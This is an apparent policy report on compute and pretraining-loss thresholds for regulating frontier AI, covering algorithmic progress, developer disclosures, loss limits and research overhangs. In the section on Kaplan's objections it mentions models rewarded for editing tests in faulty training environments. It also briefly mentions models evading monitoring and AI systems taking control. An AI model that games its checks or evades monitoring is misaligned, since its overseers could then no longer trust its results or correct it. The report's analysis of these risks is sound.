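"Yes" means that the share of newer models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This margin is wide, because at 96% twice as many models exceed the line as expected. A stronger result is that the lines still marked the upper limit on most benchmarks for another 2,400 models, released as late as March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

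This supports using compute as a filter, at least for open models. The study also found that compute predicts what people can get out of a base model through post-training better than it predicts the base model's own scores. Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, while the top scores after post-training rose much more consistently. Part of that consistency probably comes from looking at the best of many models, since one badly trained model can't lower the top scores.

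The ranking is still rough. For each benchmark, the researchers compared the S-shaped curve with a flat line that ignored compute. On newer models, the curve's error was only about 21% lower by the standard measure.

Some differences between models have little to do with compute. Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. In the newer data, three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only one clearly rose with compute. If a dangerous skill depends mainly on the other two, a compute filter will be poor at finding the models that have it.

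None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous ability. The researchers also tested each line only within the compute range of the earlier models, so the results are weak evidence about models larger than any used to fit the lines.

### How algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, through better data, architectures and training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $r$ each year, an ability that now takes $C_0$ will take

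$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

after $t$ years. Suppose that $r$ is 3 and that a regulator sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP because models of that size have begun to worry people. After three years, a developer can match those models with $10^{26}/27$, or about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and the threshold will miss the result.

The rate makes a big difference. If the gains from data and from methods in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year:

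| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute that matches today's $10^{26}$ FLOP in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | $5.3\times10^{25}$ | $1.5\times10^{25}$ |
| 3-fold | $3.3\times10^{25}$ | $3.7\times10^{24}$ |
| 5-fold | $2.0\times10^{25}$ | $8.0\times10^{23}$ |

A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but there is no single rate to follow. In the leaderboard data, the upper line for mathematics rose quickly at fixed compute, while the lines for four other benchmarks hardly moved. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale. On MATH Level 5, newer models scored above the old line mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at lower compute.

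Model size is an even less stable guide to capability than compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the study, the estimated upper line for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that gain required more compute, because developers now train small models on much more text, but a rule based on the number of parameters would have treated all these models alike.

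Algorithmic progress may now matter more than growth in compute. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress in AI. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A regulator who watched only compute could have missed that acceleration.

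### What developers have disclosed about compute

Companies usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, some considerably less. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that these include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the compute figure covers both pretraining and post-training.

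McCandlish concluded that a $10^{26}$ compute threshold can miss highly capable models, and said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation for this reason. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, two companies can get models of different ability from the same compute, so ranking their models by compute may give the wrong order.

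The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions, and someone replying to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't plot compute against scores for its models. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

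When developers don't disclose training compute, outsiders have to estimate it from guesses about hardware. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the compute for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's large models, by assuming the company devoted 300 megawatts of computing capacity to it. That would power about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together can do $4\times10^{20}$ operations a second. Over three months, at 40% of full speed, they would complete about $1.3\times10^{27}$ operations. If Anthropic had used half as many chips for half as long, the total would be a quarter as large.

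One H100 running for three months at 40% of full speed completes about $6\times10^{21}$ operations, so a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in that time takes about 16,000 chips, and a run of $10^{25}$ takes about 1,600. backslashN raises a concern about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train leading models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, inspectors have to track many more clusters, including fairly small ones.

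Anthropic (2026) had already proposed a lower threshold in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt small companies and universities, including a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about two years of progress. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

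### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid some of these problems. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, its model may fall below a compute threshold, but a loss limit would still cover it. A METR employee, speaking personally in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A loss limit removes the need to assume a fixed relation between compute and loss, but leaves the other three of the four steps in place.

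When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, he proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would agree not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One such milestone would be finding a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits and milestones would follow.

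He expects major new abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted by Davidmanheim in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026). The proposal therefore uses loss only to decide when developers should stop and check.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. At the pace METR estimated for 2026, it would take about five months to get from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to 0.70, and about six to get to 0.68. At the slower pace of the preceding years, it would take about three to four years. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than Astra's, so it could take less time.

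Scaling laws are well suited to one part of this plan, because a developer could use them to predict before training whether a run would cross the limit.

The same loss would mean different things at different companies, though. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't proposing a specific rule and that adjusting for the tokenizer was easy. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also suggests that an independent organisation could fairly easily build a shared set of test text. Neither the adjustment nor the shared test text would correct for differences in training data.

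### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan supports the search for shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Another Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes these drawbacks.

His most basic objection is that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index. Pachocki had listed the same weakness himself. Ivanov estimates that open models with equal loss improve about half as fast as the best open models. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Over two years, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 14 points instead of 27. They could easily rise by more, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of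 improving their models.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily distort the measure by raising the loss without making the model less capable. For example, a developer could add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary, give it a probability of 6% at every point in the text, and scale down all the other probabilities to make room. The loss would rise by $-\ln 0.94$, or about 0.062, on every token, which is slightly more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and 0.70. If the developer then blocked the token in the finished product, the model would behave exactly as it did before.

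An auditor would spot this trick at once, and Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch most flagrant cheating. Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Honest changes are harder to judge, because a company may have good technical reasons for a choice that also raises the measured loss. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, such as benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on similar questions.

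The remaining objection is that a loss limit may make development riskier. If companies can't improve pretraining, they have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Reinforcement learning uses environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a faulty environment can reward cheating. For example, a coding environment might reward a model for passing tests but also let it edit them. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

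This objection applies to any limit on pretraining alone, including one on pretraining compute. A limit on total training compute would also cover reinforcement learning, but it would bring back the problem of algorithmic progress. Kaplan's argument also depends on how quickly companies could expand reinforcement learning. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much of it as they usefully can, so a loss limit might change their plans less than he fears.

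### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Another problem is that research continues while a limit is in force. Lorica reports Kaplan's warning that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, call the result an overhang, a stock of better methods that no company has yet used in a large run. If the limit ends or a company breaks it, ability could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. A rival that never agreed to the limit could make the same jump by stealing the methods.

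They also think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that surpasses the best human AI researchers. Such a system could then help build even more capable ones without any fall in pretraining loss, so the limit would no longer achieve its purpose.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. An overhang is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good, and a working agreement on loss could be extended to cover post-training. They would prefer that the agreement also restrict pretraining research.

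An alternative is to limit the resources for research rather than the properties of a model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute among serving customers, safety work and improving their models' capabilities, and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, and say this would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control. Unlike a compute threshold, the cap doesn't require anyone to infer a model's abilities from its training run, but the estimated delay depends on how much capabilities research slows when it has less compute.

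Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two reflect the effects of post-training, which loss does not measure. But developers can measure these two only after a model exists, whereas they can estimate compute and loss before training it.
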